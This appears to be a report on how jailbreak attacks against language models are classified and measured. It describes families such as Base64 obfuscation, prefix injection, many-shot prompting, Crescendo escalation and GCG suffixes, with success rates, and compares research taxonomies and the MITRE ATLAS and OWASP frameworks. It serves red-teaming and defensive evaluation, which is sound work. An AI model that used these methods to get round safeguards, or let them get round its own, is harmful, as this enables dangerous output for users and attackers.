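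Developers can't prevent this family of jailbreaks by training a model to ignore users' reasons, because a reason sometimes should change the answer. For example, a pharmacist asking about dangerous drug combinations may need more detail than a member of the public. The model usually can't check whether the user is a pharmacist, so an honest professional and an attacker can send identical prompts.

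Giarrusso and colleagues include in the family prompts that repeat an instruction until the model complies, which is an odd fit because repetition gives the model no new reason to comply. They also include false claims that the model has already fulfilled the same request, which resemble the invented history in a many-shot prompt. MITRE's "high priority objective", where the attacker presents compliance as necessary for completing the user's main task, is also borderline because it could count as persuasion or as an attempt to reorder the model's instructions.

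### Encoding, translation and obfuscation

Obfuscation attacks change the form of a harmful request so that safeguards are less likely to recognise it. The attacker might misspell sensitive words, insert punctuation between letters, replace letters with similar-looking symbols, translate the request into a less common language or convert it into a code such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The model must still be able to recover the request, either by following decoding instructions in the prompt or by recognising the form itself.

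"Obfuscation" is an older term in computer security for disguising malicious code so that a scanner misses it but the computer still runs it. Kang and colleagues used the term for jailbreaks in 2023, while others wrote of "character-level encoding" or "orthographic techniques". An obfuscated jailbreak most closely resembles disguised malicious code when a separate filter misses text that the chat model understands.

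A request written in another language or code can get past either the chat model or a separate filter. The chat model's general training covers many languages and codes, but its safety training covers fewer, a gap that Wei and colleagues (2023) called "mismatched generalisation". A filter may check for particular words or patterns and miss the same meaning in another form.

According to Maple and colleagues, the attack also fails on models below a certain level of ability, because they can't interpret the transformed request and so give a harmless reply. A more capable model can interpret it, and the attack then works unless safety training covers that form. A model could therefore become more vulnerable as it improves, even if its safety training stays the same.

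Hong and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they ran several kinds of single-turn attack on 11 models. The attacks turned harmful answers into harmless ones for 20.3 per cent of test prompts on five open-weight models and 4.2 per cent on six hosted models, in some cases because the model had difficulty understanding the rewritten request. The attacks produced new harmful answers at similar rates in both groups, about 20 to 21 per cent. A red team that looked only at the overall success rate could mistake poor comprehension for a better defence.

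The family's boundaries are unclear because almost any rewriting changes a prompt's form. *MultiBreak* puts synonyms and foreign languages in the same class as Base64, although synonyms leave the text readable and Base64 normally requires decoding. Translation is even harder to classify, because an English speaker may translate a request to avoid a filter, while someone else may write the same words because it is their first language. Only the writer's intention distinguishes the two cases. A test based on the text alone could check whether a defence handles the request differently from its plain English version.

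A smaller dispute is over how to classify similar-looking symbols. In the methodology paper, Maple and colleagues describe them as character-level "perturbations", which are small changes to a prompt's surface, but they also have a class within encoding for tricks that use Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each written character. Splitting is also a borderline case, because putting full stops between the letters of a word disguises the word's form, while dividing a request into harmless-looking parts for the model to reassemble also hides the request's purpose.

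### Constrained output formats

Other prompts restrict the answer to a form in which a refusal would be out of place. The attacker might demand a table, code or a data format such as JSON, specify the reply's first words, or forbid phrases that models use when they refuse.

Hong and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to safety training that generalises poorly to unusual formats. If most refusals in the training data are conversational paragraphs, the model has less practice at refusing inside a table. A second explanation applies to prescribed openings. A model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a refusal is a less natural continuation once the reply has begun with agreement. Giarrusso and colleagues similarly attribute "prefix injection", which Wei and colleagues described in 2023, to the model's tendency to stay coherent.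 The term covers both prescribed openings and false text that the model mistakes for part of its own conversation.

In the Rome exercise, prefix injection succeeded in 19 conversations, or 31.1 per cent of those that used it. The students often combined it with other techniques, so the prescribed opening may not have caused all of these successes. It was most effective with "objective juxtaposition", which pairs a legitimate goal with a harmful one, and the combination succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations.

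The benchmark's nearest category, "Wrappers and schemas", covers structured containers for a request. An attacker can put a harmful instruction inside a code comment, which changes the format of the input, ask for the answer as code, which changes the format of the output, or do both. Putting the instruction in a comment overlaps with obfuscation, because the surrounding code can hide it. Banning structured output would break many ordinary applications that require JSON so that other programs can read the model's replies.

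### Many-shot prompting

A many-shot prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which a user asks harmful questions and an assistant answers them. The attacker puts the real question at the end. The topics, wording and number of exchanges vary, but the assistant in them always complies.

The attack uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. In ordinary use, a company can show a model a few customer complaints with the right department beside each one, and the model will sort the next complaint in the same way. Researchers call this "few-shot" prompting, with each example counting as a shot. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) named the jailbreak version and found that it became more effective as the number of examples grew.

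Unlike an encoded prompt, a many-shot prompt can present its harmful questions and answers in plain language. This gives a safeguard classifier that reads the whole prompt plenty of evidence that it is harmful. The chat model receives the same text but may continue the pattern in the examples.

No particular number separates few-shot from many-shot. A prompt with one invented exchange uses the same kind of false history on a smaller scale, and Giarrusso and colleagues would probably call it prefix injection. If an attacker instead gets the model to answer several borderline questions in a real conversation before asking a worse one, the record of compliance is genuine and the attack is multi-turn.

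Long prompts without examples are a different borderline case. Giarrusso and colleagues describe "context saturation", where an attacker surrounds a request with so much text that the model nears the limit of what it can read at once. Hong and colleagues list harmful demonstrations under both in-context learning and context length. To separate the two causes, a tester could replace the examples with harmless text of the same length. Length would be the more likely cause if the attack still worked, and the examples would be if it failed.

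Giarrusso and colleagues group many-shot prompting, gradual escalation and false facts into one family, which succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations, or 17.2 per cent. That figure doesn't give a success rate for many-shot prompting alone. They call the family "data poisoning", which usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here the attacker changes only the conversation.

### Multi-turn escalation

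Multi-turn escalation spreads an attack over a conversation. The attacker starts with a harmless topic, then uses each reply to move closer to the withheld content. The number of turns and the techniques vary, but later messages always depend on earlier ones.

The best-known version is Crescendo, named after the musical term for a gradual increase in loudness. Russinovich and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), reported a success rate above 70 per cent. The usual explanation is that each message looks harmless alone, so a defence that checks messages separately misses the direction of the conversation. The model also tends to build on its own earlier replies, so a late message may only ask it to expand on something it has already written.

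Hong and colleagues distinguish this gradual increase in harmfulness from attacks that divide a harmful purpose among several harmless-looking turns. An attacker who needs three pieces of information could ask for them in any order, without escalating. Repeated attempts in fresh conversations differ from both because the model has no record of earlier attempts.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, groups them by intent and warns that methods with the same intent don't necessarily work in the same way. Some methods spread the evidence of an attack over separate sessions or branches of a conversation, so a defence that examines only one session misses some of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, doesn't compare published success rates directly because the studies used different turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

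The multi-turn family is defined by how an attack is delivered, so an attacker can use any of the text families within it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore label each turn separately. *MultiBreak* instead lists "multi-turn escalation" (5,796 entries) and "role and scene manipulation" (3,707 entries) as separate categories. A conversation that gradually develops a role-play scene fits both, but a developer who saw only the escalation label wouldn't learn that the scene was also part of the attack.

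### Automatically optimised text

In one family of jailbreaks, an attacker uses a program to search for a prompt that works. The text and the search method vary, but the program always generates candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request. GCG uses the model's weights to estimate which changes to the string would make the model more likely to agree, tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The finished string often looks like nonsense. The search requires access to a model's weights, but the string sometimes works on other models whose weights are secret.

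The usual explanation for why the search succeeds is that safety training covers only a small part of the possible inputs, so a search can find exceptions that people wouldn't think to try. This doesn't explain what a particular string does to the model, and two strings found by the same program could exploit different faults.

Optimised text can be readable. MITRE distinguishes programs that optimise strings directly from those that automate strategies people already use. For example, a second language model can write a role-play prompt, read the target's refusal and revise the prompt. A person could have written the same final text, so a defender who saw only the prompt couldn't tell whether a person or a program wrote it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore classify these prompts by their text, and they group nonsense strings with other text that is hard to inspect.

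The Rome exercise shows that the label can depend on a prompt's history. The students didn't have the time or resources to run an optimiser, but they could paste in strings that earlier researchers had found. If an attack relied mainly on one of these strings, Giarrusso and colleagues labelled it "automatic", which they treat as a separate dimension from their seven families. Their encoding family also includes a category for short trigger phrases, including ones discovered by programs. Automatic attacks had the highest success rate of any group, 12 out of 51, but this is a small sample from one small model.

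### Which families still worked in 2025 and 2026

The success rates that made several families well known date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since changed their models. A recent comparison of attack categories comes from MLCommons rather than from a developer reporting on its own products. Maple and colleagues, who published the results in October 2026, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and as single-turn attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent for the plain requests to 18.65 per cent for the attacks.

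Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7 per cent of the time, and wrappers and schemas 32.8 per cent. The rates for encoding, direct override and both categories of small text changes ranged from 12.0 to 14.9 per cent, only slightly above the rate for plain requests. Attacks that framed a request as justified or put it in a structured format worked better than those that changed how it was written. But the rate for encoding may be low partly because some models couldn't decode the prompts.

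These figures are better for comparing families than for estimating the true rate of unsafe replies. On human-labelled replies, the automated evaluator missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The rate of wrong flags must vary across the benchmark, because a uniform 37.9 per cent would produce a measured unsafe rate at least that high even if every reply were safe. This variation could bias the comparison between families. The benchmark also averages fewer than two attacks per reported category, so one unusually strong or weak attack could change a category's position.

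Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak, failed to understand it, or produced replies that the evaluator misread. A model that recognises the form might also refuse a harmless request written in the same style.

The benchmark doesn't test multi-turn attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, published in April 2026, says that multi-turn attacks by people are still effective and that the latest models have better defences against optimised suffixes. Its evidence on the human attacks comes from a 2024 Scale AI study, so it doesn't establish how well these attacks work on current models.

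## Do research taxonomies put the same prompt in the same class?

Two red teams can label the same prompt differently because they use different taxonomies, or because the taxonomy they share leaves room for judgement. Both problems affect the first of the five tests, agreement on membership. Researchers have published more than a dozen taxonomies of attacks on language models, which differ in both what they sort and how they sort it.

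### From ten techniques to 507 classes

In an early taxonomy, Liu and colleagues (2023) sorted existing jailbreak prompts by technique. Giarrusso and colleagues summarise it as ten techniques in three families, including "pretending" and "privilege escalation". Yu and colleagues (2024) worked from strategies they had observed among real users and also found ten patterns, but grouped them into five categories.

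Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) ran HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking language models, collected 600,000 adversarial prompts and classified the techniques in them. A competition is a good way to discover techniques, but contestants repeat whatever works on the set tasks, which skews the count for each technique.

Giarrusso and colleagues merged earlier schemes into seven families on three levels, and defined each family by the main way its prompts get past safeguards. These classes don't always match the older ones exactly. For example, "fictional framing" corresponds to Yu's "imagined scenario" but only partly overlaps with Yu's "joking pretext". Anyone converting Yu's labels to the newer scheme would have to reread the prompts labelled "joking pretext".

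Hong and colleagues sort attack methods from the research literature rather than individual prompts. They divide the methods first by whether the attacker can only send messages or can also access the model's internal workings, then by where the attacker intervenes and how the attack searches for or exploits a weakness. This gives seven groups with 22 subcategories, and each method gets every label that applies to it. GPT-4.1 helped with a preliminary grouping of the papers, then the researchers reviewed them by hand and revised the categories over several rounds.

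The schemes agree on some prompts. Giarrusso's scheme and Hong's would both put a harmful request in Base64 in an encoding class. But Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play and fiction in one family, while Hong and colleagues put them in different groups, with role-play under "behavior vulnerabilities" and narratives under "intent concealment".

Translation into a less common language is harder still to classify. Giarrusso and colleagues put it in their encoding family but treat it separately from other encodings. Hong and colleagues mention translation under obfuscation but less common languages under bypassing defences, so the attack could have either label or both. The MLCommons taxonomy leaves out multilingual attacks.

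The number of classes also varies widely. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) describe a taxonomy with 507 classes at its lowest level, which they built to check whether existing benchmarks together cover the attacks that language models face. They extracted 401 of the classes from 932 security studies and derived the other 106 from a threat model, a systematic account of what attackers could try. They arranged the classes in a grid of four targets and six techniques based on STRIDE, an older software security checklist of six kinds of threat.

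A developer can learn more from a narrow class such as CWE-89 than from the broader CWE-943, but each added class creates new boundaries that labellers can disagree about. A scheme with 507 classes may still be as reliable as one with ten if its definitions are clearer, but only a test with independent labellers could show whether it is.

### The Rome dataset and automatic detection

Giarrusso and colleagues built their taxonomy partly from the conversations they labelled with it. They started with published techniques, refined the classes as they saw what the students had tried, and labelled the conversations by hand. Of the 1,364 conversations, 185 contained successful attacks.

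Most conversations had several labels. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, or almost 1.7 families per conversation, even though 110 conversations used no technique. This overlap makes the success rates hard to interpret. Impersonation and fiction succeeded in 105 of 696 conversations, but some of those conversations also contained an instruction override or a prescribed opening. DAN prompts, for example, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, and each success counts towards two families because the prompts combine fictional framing with goal-conflicting techniques.

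The researchers also tested whether their taxonomy could help a model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations and asked it to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". GPT-5 detected 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9 per cent) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0 per cent) with it. The taxonomy added 13 detections and removed 2, and GPT-5 missed 18 attacks both times. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur about 0.7 per cent of the time.

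All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. A detector that labelled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100 per cent. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise particular techniques, or it may have made the model more likely to flag any prompt with a persona or capital letters. Repeating the test with harmless role-play and ordinary translation requests would help distinguish these explanations.

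### The one-leaf rule in the MLCommons taxonomy

Maple and colleagues designed their taxonomy for a benchmark, which needs more consistent labels than a survey does. An earlier MLCommons benchmark, version 0.5, grouped its attacks under informal labels, so users couldn't easily tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. An apparent improvement between releases could also have come from a change in the mix of attacks rather than in the model.

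Version 0.7, published in February 2026, is therefore a classification and testing method without benchmark results. MLCommons (2026) lists "non-deterministic labeling" among the problems it addresses, meaning that the same prompt can receive different labels. Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy:

1. It covers only attacks made through a single prompt, so that testers don't confuse a weakness to prompts with corrupted training data or a fault in the surrounding software.
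2. Its top level sorts attacks by how they work, rather than by the harm they cause.
3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one "leaf", which is a class at the lowest level of the tree.
4. Each division of a class uses one criterion.
5. Each class contains concrete prompts that testers can run.
6. It covers the main kinds of prompt manipulation.

The resulting tree has four branches, eight categories and 17 leaves.

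| Branch | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes characters or wording while keeping the meaning of the request | Plain perturbations; transfer text perturbations |
| Encoding abuse | Hides or transforms the request with codes, special characters or rigid formats | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | Openly tells the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona | Direct override patterns; role-play and templates |
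| Composition and ordering | Arranges harmless and harmful parts within one prompt | Content framing and deception; assembly of a request from fragments |

The team searched for research from 2015 to 2025, recorded why it included or excluded each source, and drafted the tree's branches from existing knowledge. It then placed each attack from the collection in the draft. When an attack fitted several leaves or none, the team first tightened the definitions and, if that failed, split or merged classes. It then placed the whole collection again. The team could stop only when every attack had exactly one leaf, so any finished tree would fit this collection. Another team could still disagree about where new prompts belong.

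Some of Maple and colleagues' category boundaries don't seem to follow their own rule that membership depends only on "the observable properties of the prompt". They define a plain perturbation as one that the attacker edits by hand for a particular prompt, and a transfer perturbation as one designed for reuse, usually with the help of a program. Both categories include paraphrases. The text of a paraphrase doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it, so a labeller may be unable to choose between the two.

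An automated search that changes both a prompt's wording and its structure could also fit two branches. The perturbation branch includes strings that a program has optimised to work on many models, and the composition branch includes programs that repeatedly refine a prompt's structure.

When a prompt combines techniques, the team assigns it to the leaf that matches the "dominant" mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, the prompt falls outside the current taxonomy, and Maple and colleagues list compound attacks under future work. This keeps the classes tidy but may leave out a large share of real attacks, since most of the Rome conversations had several labels. That proportion isn't a direct estimate of the share left out, because many of the conversations had several turns, which the MLCommons taxonomy excludes anyway, and some probably had one dominant technique.

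### How the MLCommons team scored earlier taxonomies

The methodology paper has a table showing which of the six requirements each prompt-focused taxonomy meets. Four schemes meet one requirement, including a scheme by Peláez-González and colleagues that sorts attacks by their causes. HackAPrompt's scheme, an earlier version of Hong's, and one by Rababah and colleagues each meet two. Giarrusso's scheme, which the table lists under co-author Sorokoletova's name, meets three, the most of any earlier scheme. The MLCommons taxonomy meets all six.

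Maple and colleagues scored their own scheme against requirements they had written for their own kind of benchmark. A taxonomy that covers multi-turn attacks can't meet the single-prompt requirement, although many red teams would want that coverage. Hong and colleagues deliberately allow several labels because they think a single dominant label would hide combinations of techniques, so a missing tick for the one-leaf rule reflects a different design choice. The table also omits frameworks written for risk management, such as those from OWASP and NIST, because they don't classify individual prompts.

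At least one of the six ticked requirements is only partly met. The sixth lists translation among the main strategies that a taxonomy should cover, but the same paper excludes multilingual and cross-lingual attacks. The claim that each prompt has exactly one leaf also needs evidence beyond a tick, since it depends on whether different people using the scheme choose the same leaf for the same prompt.

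### Measuring agreement between labellers

The simplest measure is the share of prompts to which two people give the same label. But they will agree on some prompts by chance, especially if there are few classes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

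Suppose two people sort 100 prompts into the four MLCommons branches and agree on 70. If both use each branch equally often, the chance that they both pick a given branch is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Across four branches, they would agree by chance on 4/16 of the prompts, or 25. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6.

In an unbalanced collection, the same 70 agreements can be barely better than chance. Suppose two people choose only between "role-play" and "other", and each labels 80 of the 100 prompts as role-play. They would agree on 68 prompts by chance (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so kappa is only about 0.06. Many informal jailbreak collections are unbalanced because well-known role-play prompts dominate them.

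Leaving out difficult prompts can also raise the score. If 30 of the 100 prompts in the four-branch example have no dominant mechanism, the two people might agree on 63 of the 70 clear prompts but only 7 of the 30 mixed ones. Removing the mixed prompts would then raise agreement from 70 to 90 per cent and, if chance agreement stays at 25 per cent, kappa from 0.6 to about 0.87. A fairer test would make "no dominant mechanism" a fifth label, because people can disagree about that too.

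Maple and colleagues treat agreement between independent annotators as a prerequisite for a useful benchmark, so they wrote a definition for every class in their taxonomy, plus an example and inclusion and exclusion cues for each leaf. The benchmark they published in October 2026 uses the taxonomy unchanged, but its reliability figures are for judging whether a model's reply is harmful, not for classifying prompts. Nine people independently assessed 40 replies. Reliability was 0.88 for the final decision on whether a reply was unsafe, 0.54 for whether it legitimised the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled the harm. Maple and colleagues don't name the statistic, so these numbers may not be kappas.

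So the reviewers were more consistent about the verdict than about the reasons for it. Similarly, two people may agree that a prompt is a jailbreak but disagree about which kind it is. Outsiders also can't check how the benchmark's attacks were classified, because MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, to prevent misuse and stop developers from training models on them. Authorised auditors can see the attacks.

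The Rome study makes a more direct comparison, although one of the labellers was a model. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was given each conversation without the assistant's final reply and listed the techniques it identified as successful. With the taxonomy in its instructions, its average recall, the share of the human annotators' labels that it also found, was 0.26 for the seven families, 0.20 at the second level and 0.23 at the third. Without the taxonomy, average recall was 0.22, 0.14 and 0.17, after Giarrusso and colleagues matched GPT-5's own terms to their nearest classes.

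Even with the definitions available, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the family labels. This doesn't prove that the families are ambiguous. GPT-5 had to pick out techniques likely to make the assistant comply, so it may have left out others it detected, and it may be worse at the task than a trained person. Recall also doesn't count labels that GPT-5 added wrongly. To find out whether the definitions are the problem, the researchers would need to know how often two people assign the same labels, but their conference paper doesn't report this.

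### One compound prompt under four schemes

Taxonomies can classify a compound prompt differently even if everyone applies them carefully. Suppose a prompt tells the model that it is an unrestricted AI running in developer mode, gives a harmful request in Base64, and says that the reply must begin with a phrase of agreement. The table classifies this prompt by each taxonomy's published definitions, not by labels its authors assigned to the prompt.

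| Scheme | Where the prompt belongs |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | At least two of the three families: pretending, for the persona, and privilege escalation, for developer mode |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Four families: impersonation, privilege escalation, encoding, and goal conflict, for the prescribed opening |
| Hong and colleagues | Probably three subcategories: obfuscation and encoding, behaviour vulnerabilities, and learning mechanism exploits, for the prescribed opening |
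| Maple and colleagues | One leaf, under encoding abuse or overt carriers, or none if no mechanism dominates |

The MLCommons label depends on whether "dominant" means the most prominent part of the text, which is probably the persona, or the part that makes the attack work. To identify the part that makes the attack work, a tester has to remove each part in turn and see how the success rate changes. If the attack still worked without the persona but failed with the request in plain English, encoding would be the dominant mechanism.

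A second model might give the opposite result. If its safeguard classifier decodes Base64 but the model readily adopts personas, encoding adds nothing and the persona matters most. The same prompt would then have a different dominant mechanism for each model. The attack might also succeed only when all its parts are present, in which case a single label would be arbitrary.

A developer who receives this prompt labeled "role-play" may never check whether the classifier can read Base64. Giarrusso's four labels would give the developer more places to look, but they don't show which of the four parts the attack needed.

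### One label, several labels or a recipe

The main argument for giving each prompt a single label is that it simplifies counting. A tester can add up the classes without counting any prompt twice, choose a similar number of prompts from each class, and compare results between releases. Maple and colleagues also want to add new leaves without moving old prompts, because reclassifying prompts could make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. With 17 leaves, testing each class separately is manageable, but testing every pair would require 136 combinations, not including longer combinations or different ways of carrying out each attack.

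Counting by class assumes that the attacks in a class are similar enough to represent one another. In the October benchmark, when an attack couldn't produce a valid version of a prompt, Maple and colleagues replaced it with another attack from the same category. This is reasonable if both attacks exploit the same weakness, but otherwise the category's success rate depends partly on which attack was substituted.

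Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that removing a single method could reverse which category appeared stronger. Their own scheme, which allows several labels, didn't prevent this, because changing the number of labels can't make up for having too few methods in a category.

Allowing several labels per prompt records which techniques an attack combines. A single-label scheme might have filed many of the combined attacks from Rome under role-play, their most frequent technique, and lost the other components. Researchers can still measure agreement between labellers by calculating kappa for each label as a yes-or-no question. The separate scores can also show which labels are unclear. For example, two people might agree almost perfectly on whether a prompt contains Base64 but disagree about whether it contains persuasion.

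Labels for the techniques in a prompt don't record the order in which the attacker combined them. If an attacker encodes a request and then adds a persona, the persona stays readable, but if the attacker adds the persona first and then encodes everything, both are hidden. The two prompts get the same labels, but a filter that looks for persona language could catch the first and would miss the second unless it decodes the text.

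Compositional descriptions also record the order in which an attack's changes are applied. WildTeaming (2024) collects tactics from real conversations and combines them into new attacks. h4rm3l (2024) is a small formal language in which researchers write an attack as a sequence of changes to a prompt. Hong and colleagues list 82 attacks and six target models in h4rm3l's evaluation. Writing an attack as a sequence lets a tester remove or swap one step while keeping the others, which is the experiment needed to find out what makes a compound attack work.

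Recipes still depend on a list of basic steps, so researchers still face some of the old disputes at a smaller scale. They must decide, for example, whether replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol is the same step as misspelling a word. A detailed recipe is also easier to misuse than a label, which may limit how much a red team can publish. Different recipes can also produce the same text, so a developer who finds an attack prompt in a log may reconstruct different steps from the ones the red team recorded.

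## What do MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and NIST classify?

Companies often report jailbreaks using official frameworks rather than research taxonomies. Three well-known ones classify different things. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, and the OWASP Top 10 ranks the risks to applications built on language models. A report by NIST, the American government's standards institute, defines terms for attacks on machine learning. None of them is mainly meant to help developers repair a model, so it is fairer to judge each by its own purpose first.

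### Tactics, techniques and mitigations in ATLAS

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of "adversary tactics, techniques, and mitigations". ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. People who defend organisations use it to name what an attacker did, decide which threats to prepare for, and rehearse attacks. The first rehearsals that MITRE and its partners designed included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Recent contributors to ATLAS include banks, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike.

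A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, including reconnaissance, privilege escalation and impact. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure. MITRE links each mitigation to the techniques it might hinder, usually with a sentence or two explaining how.

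Suppose a shop has an AI agent that can issue refunds. An attacker refines a prompt in advance, uses it to get around the agent's restrictions, makes the agent call the refund tool, and takes the money. ATLAS has an identifier for each of these steps. Even if the shop can't reliably prevent the jailbreak and doesn't know why it works, it can interrupt the attack by having a person confirm each refund. MITRE lists this kind of confirmation as a mitigation for tool misuse.

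### The LLM Jailbreak entry

ATLAS gives jailbreaks a single identifier, AML.T0054, under two tactics, defence evasion and privilege escalation. MITRE generally describes defence evasion as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software", such as malware detectors, and uses "privilege escalation" in its usual software sense of gaining extra permissions. An ordinary chat jailbreak, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, may involve neither. MITRE uses the terms more broadly in the jailbreak entry, where evasion includes getting around the model's own guidelines and escalation includes making an agent use its tools for the attacker.

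The entry describes nine prompting strategies in prose. Most of them match families covered earlier, such as role-play, obfuscation and multi-turn escalation. The ninth, "affirmation", adds a word of agreement to the end of a prompt, which is similar to telling the model how to begin its reply. MITRE states that the list isn't complete, and many-shot prompting isn't on it.

None of the nine strategies has its own identifier, because the July release has no sub-techniques for jailbreaks. It does have three for prompt injection: direct, indirect and triggered (where a later action or event activates the attacker's instructions). A company that records incidents only by ATLAS identifier counts role-play, encoding and Crescendo together. Its total number of jailbreaks might barely change if encoding attacks doubled while role-play attacks halved.

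The same identifier covers changes to a model's weights. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, edit selected parts of it, attach a small set of extra weights, or remove its guardrails. MITRE notes that people share the resulting "uncensored" models in public registries. The attacker alters the model rather than the input, so these changes fall outside the narrower sense of "jailbreak" used so far.

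Attacks labelled AML.T0054 can need very different repairs. Decoding text before filtering it, or adding role-play to the training data, may help against some prompts, but neither would stop someone who has downloaded the weights and can retrain the model and run it without a filter. The developer would have had to act before release, by withholding the weights or making the safety training harder to remove. A developer who receives a report with only this label can't tell which of these problems to work on.

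### The mitigations linked to the entry

MITRE links at least four mitigations to the jailbreak entry:

- guardrails that block harmful inputs
- guidelines that instruct the model to refuse unsafe requests
- alignment, meaning training that steers the model away from unsafe prompts and responses
- testing with many kinds of jailbreak, followed by changes based on the successful ones

All four measures address prompts rather than changes to weights. MITRE lists manipulating a model as a separate technique and recommends other measures for it, such as code signing, which lets a company check that nobody has altered a model since its developer signed it. This protects the company's own copy but can't stop an attacker from modifying a copy downloaded from a public registry.

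Some of the advice is very general. MITRE uses the same sentence about alignment for five techniques: prompt injection, tool misuse, jailbreaks, system prompt extraction, and data leakage. Alignment may well help with all five, but this advice doesn't identify a cause specific to jailbreaks.

MITRE gives more specific advice for the narrower technique of prompt obfuscation, AML.T0068. It recommends guardrails that "decode, normalize, inspect, and block" concealed instructions, so an engineer knows which component to change and what it should do. CWE-943 and the narrower CWE-89 differ in a similar way. If MITRE divided the jailbreak entry into sub-techniques, it could perhaps give similarly specific advice for some of them. For a multi-turn sub-technique, for example, it could recommend a filter that checks the whole conversation.

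More entries would also create more overlap. A harmful request in Base64 already fits both the jailbreak and obfuscation techniques, and arguably direct prompt injection, since MITRE's description of that sub-technique includes generating harmful content. Overlap is acceptable in a catalogue of attackers' actions because one attack can involve several techniques, but it causes problems when people count each identifier as a separate incident.

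Of the four mitigations, testing is the closest to a repair procedure. MITRE recommends trying multi-turn, multilingual, encoded and other jailbreaks, both by hand and automatically. The developer then uses the successful attacks to improve the guardrails and training, and adds them to regression tests, which repeat old attacks after each change. These tests can show that a known attack has started working again, but not that a differently worded one would fail.

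### What the OWASP Top 10 ranks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. It is written for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. These readers may have far more possible problems than they have time to fix, and the ranking helps them decide which to fix first.

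An SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP lists the ten risks in the order below. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since OWASP doesn't divide its list this way.

| Rank | Risk | What the name mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An attack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A harmful result |
| 3 | Excessive agency | A design flaw |
| 4 | Supply chain | The route by which a problem enters |
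| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attack |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | A missing limit |
| 7 | Misinformation | A harmful result |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | A harmful result |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | A component where flaws occur |
| 10 | Improper output handling | A flaw in the application's code |

One incident can involve several of these risks. If hidden text in a document makes an assistant email a customer's records to a stranger, prompt injection is the attack, disclosure is the result, and excessive agency may be the reason the assistant could send the email. Mixing attacks, results and causes would be a serious fault in a scheme for classifying causes, but it matters less in a list of priorities, because a team can reduce the same danger in several ways.

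Some of the OWASP risk categories help engineers choose fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributes excessive agency mainly to agents having too much functionality, permission or autonomy, and recommends giving them fewer tools with narrower permissions. An engineer can find an agent's permissions in its configuration and remove the unnecessary ones.

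Hidden context exposure is another useful class. It was called "System Prompt Leakage" in 2025, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by Invicti, which sells application security tools. OWASP widened the entry to cover anything in the model's input that the user can't see, such as tool descriptions. The advice is to assume that attackers can discover this material and so keep passwords and other secrets out of it. This protects the secrets whichever prompt an attacker uses to extract the text. Prompt injection has no comparable remedy, because an application can't keep all untrusted text away from a model whose job is to read it.

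### Votes, incidents and prompt injection

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that the project built classifiers to read the records. Of these, 6,639, or about 86 per cent, had enough detail to sort. The incident ranking therefore depends on the classifiers' accuracy as well as on what people reported.

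Invicti reports that practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have ranked outside the top ten on the incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and finished seventh.

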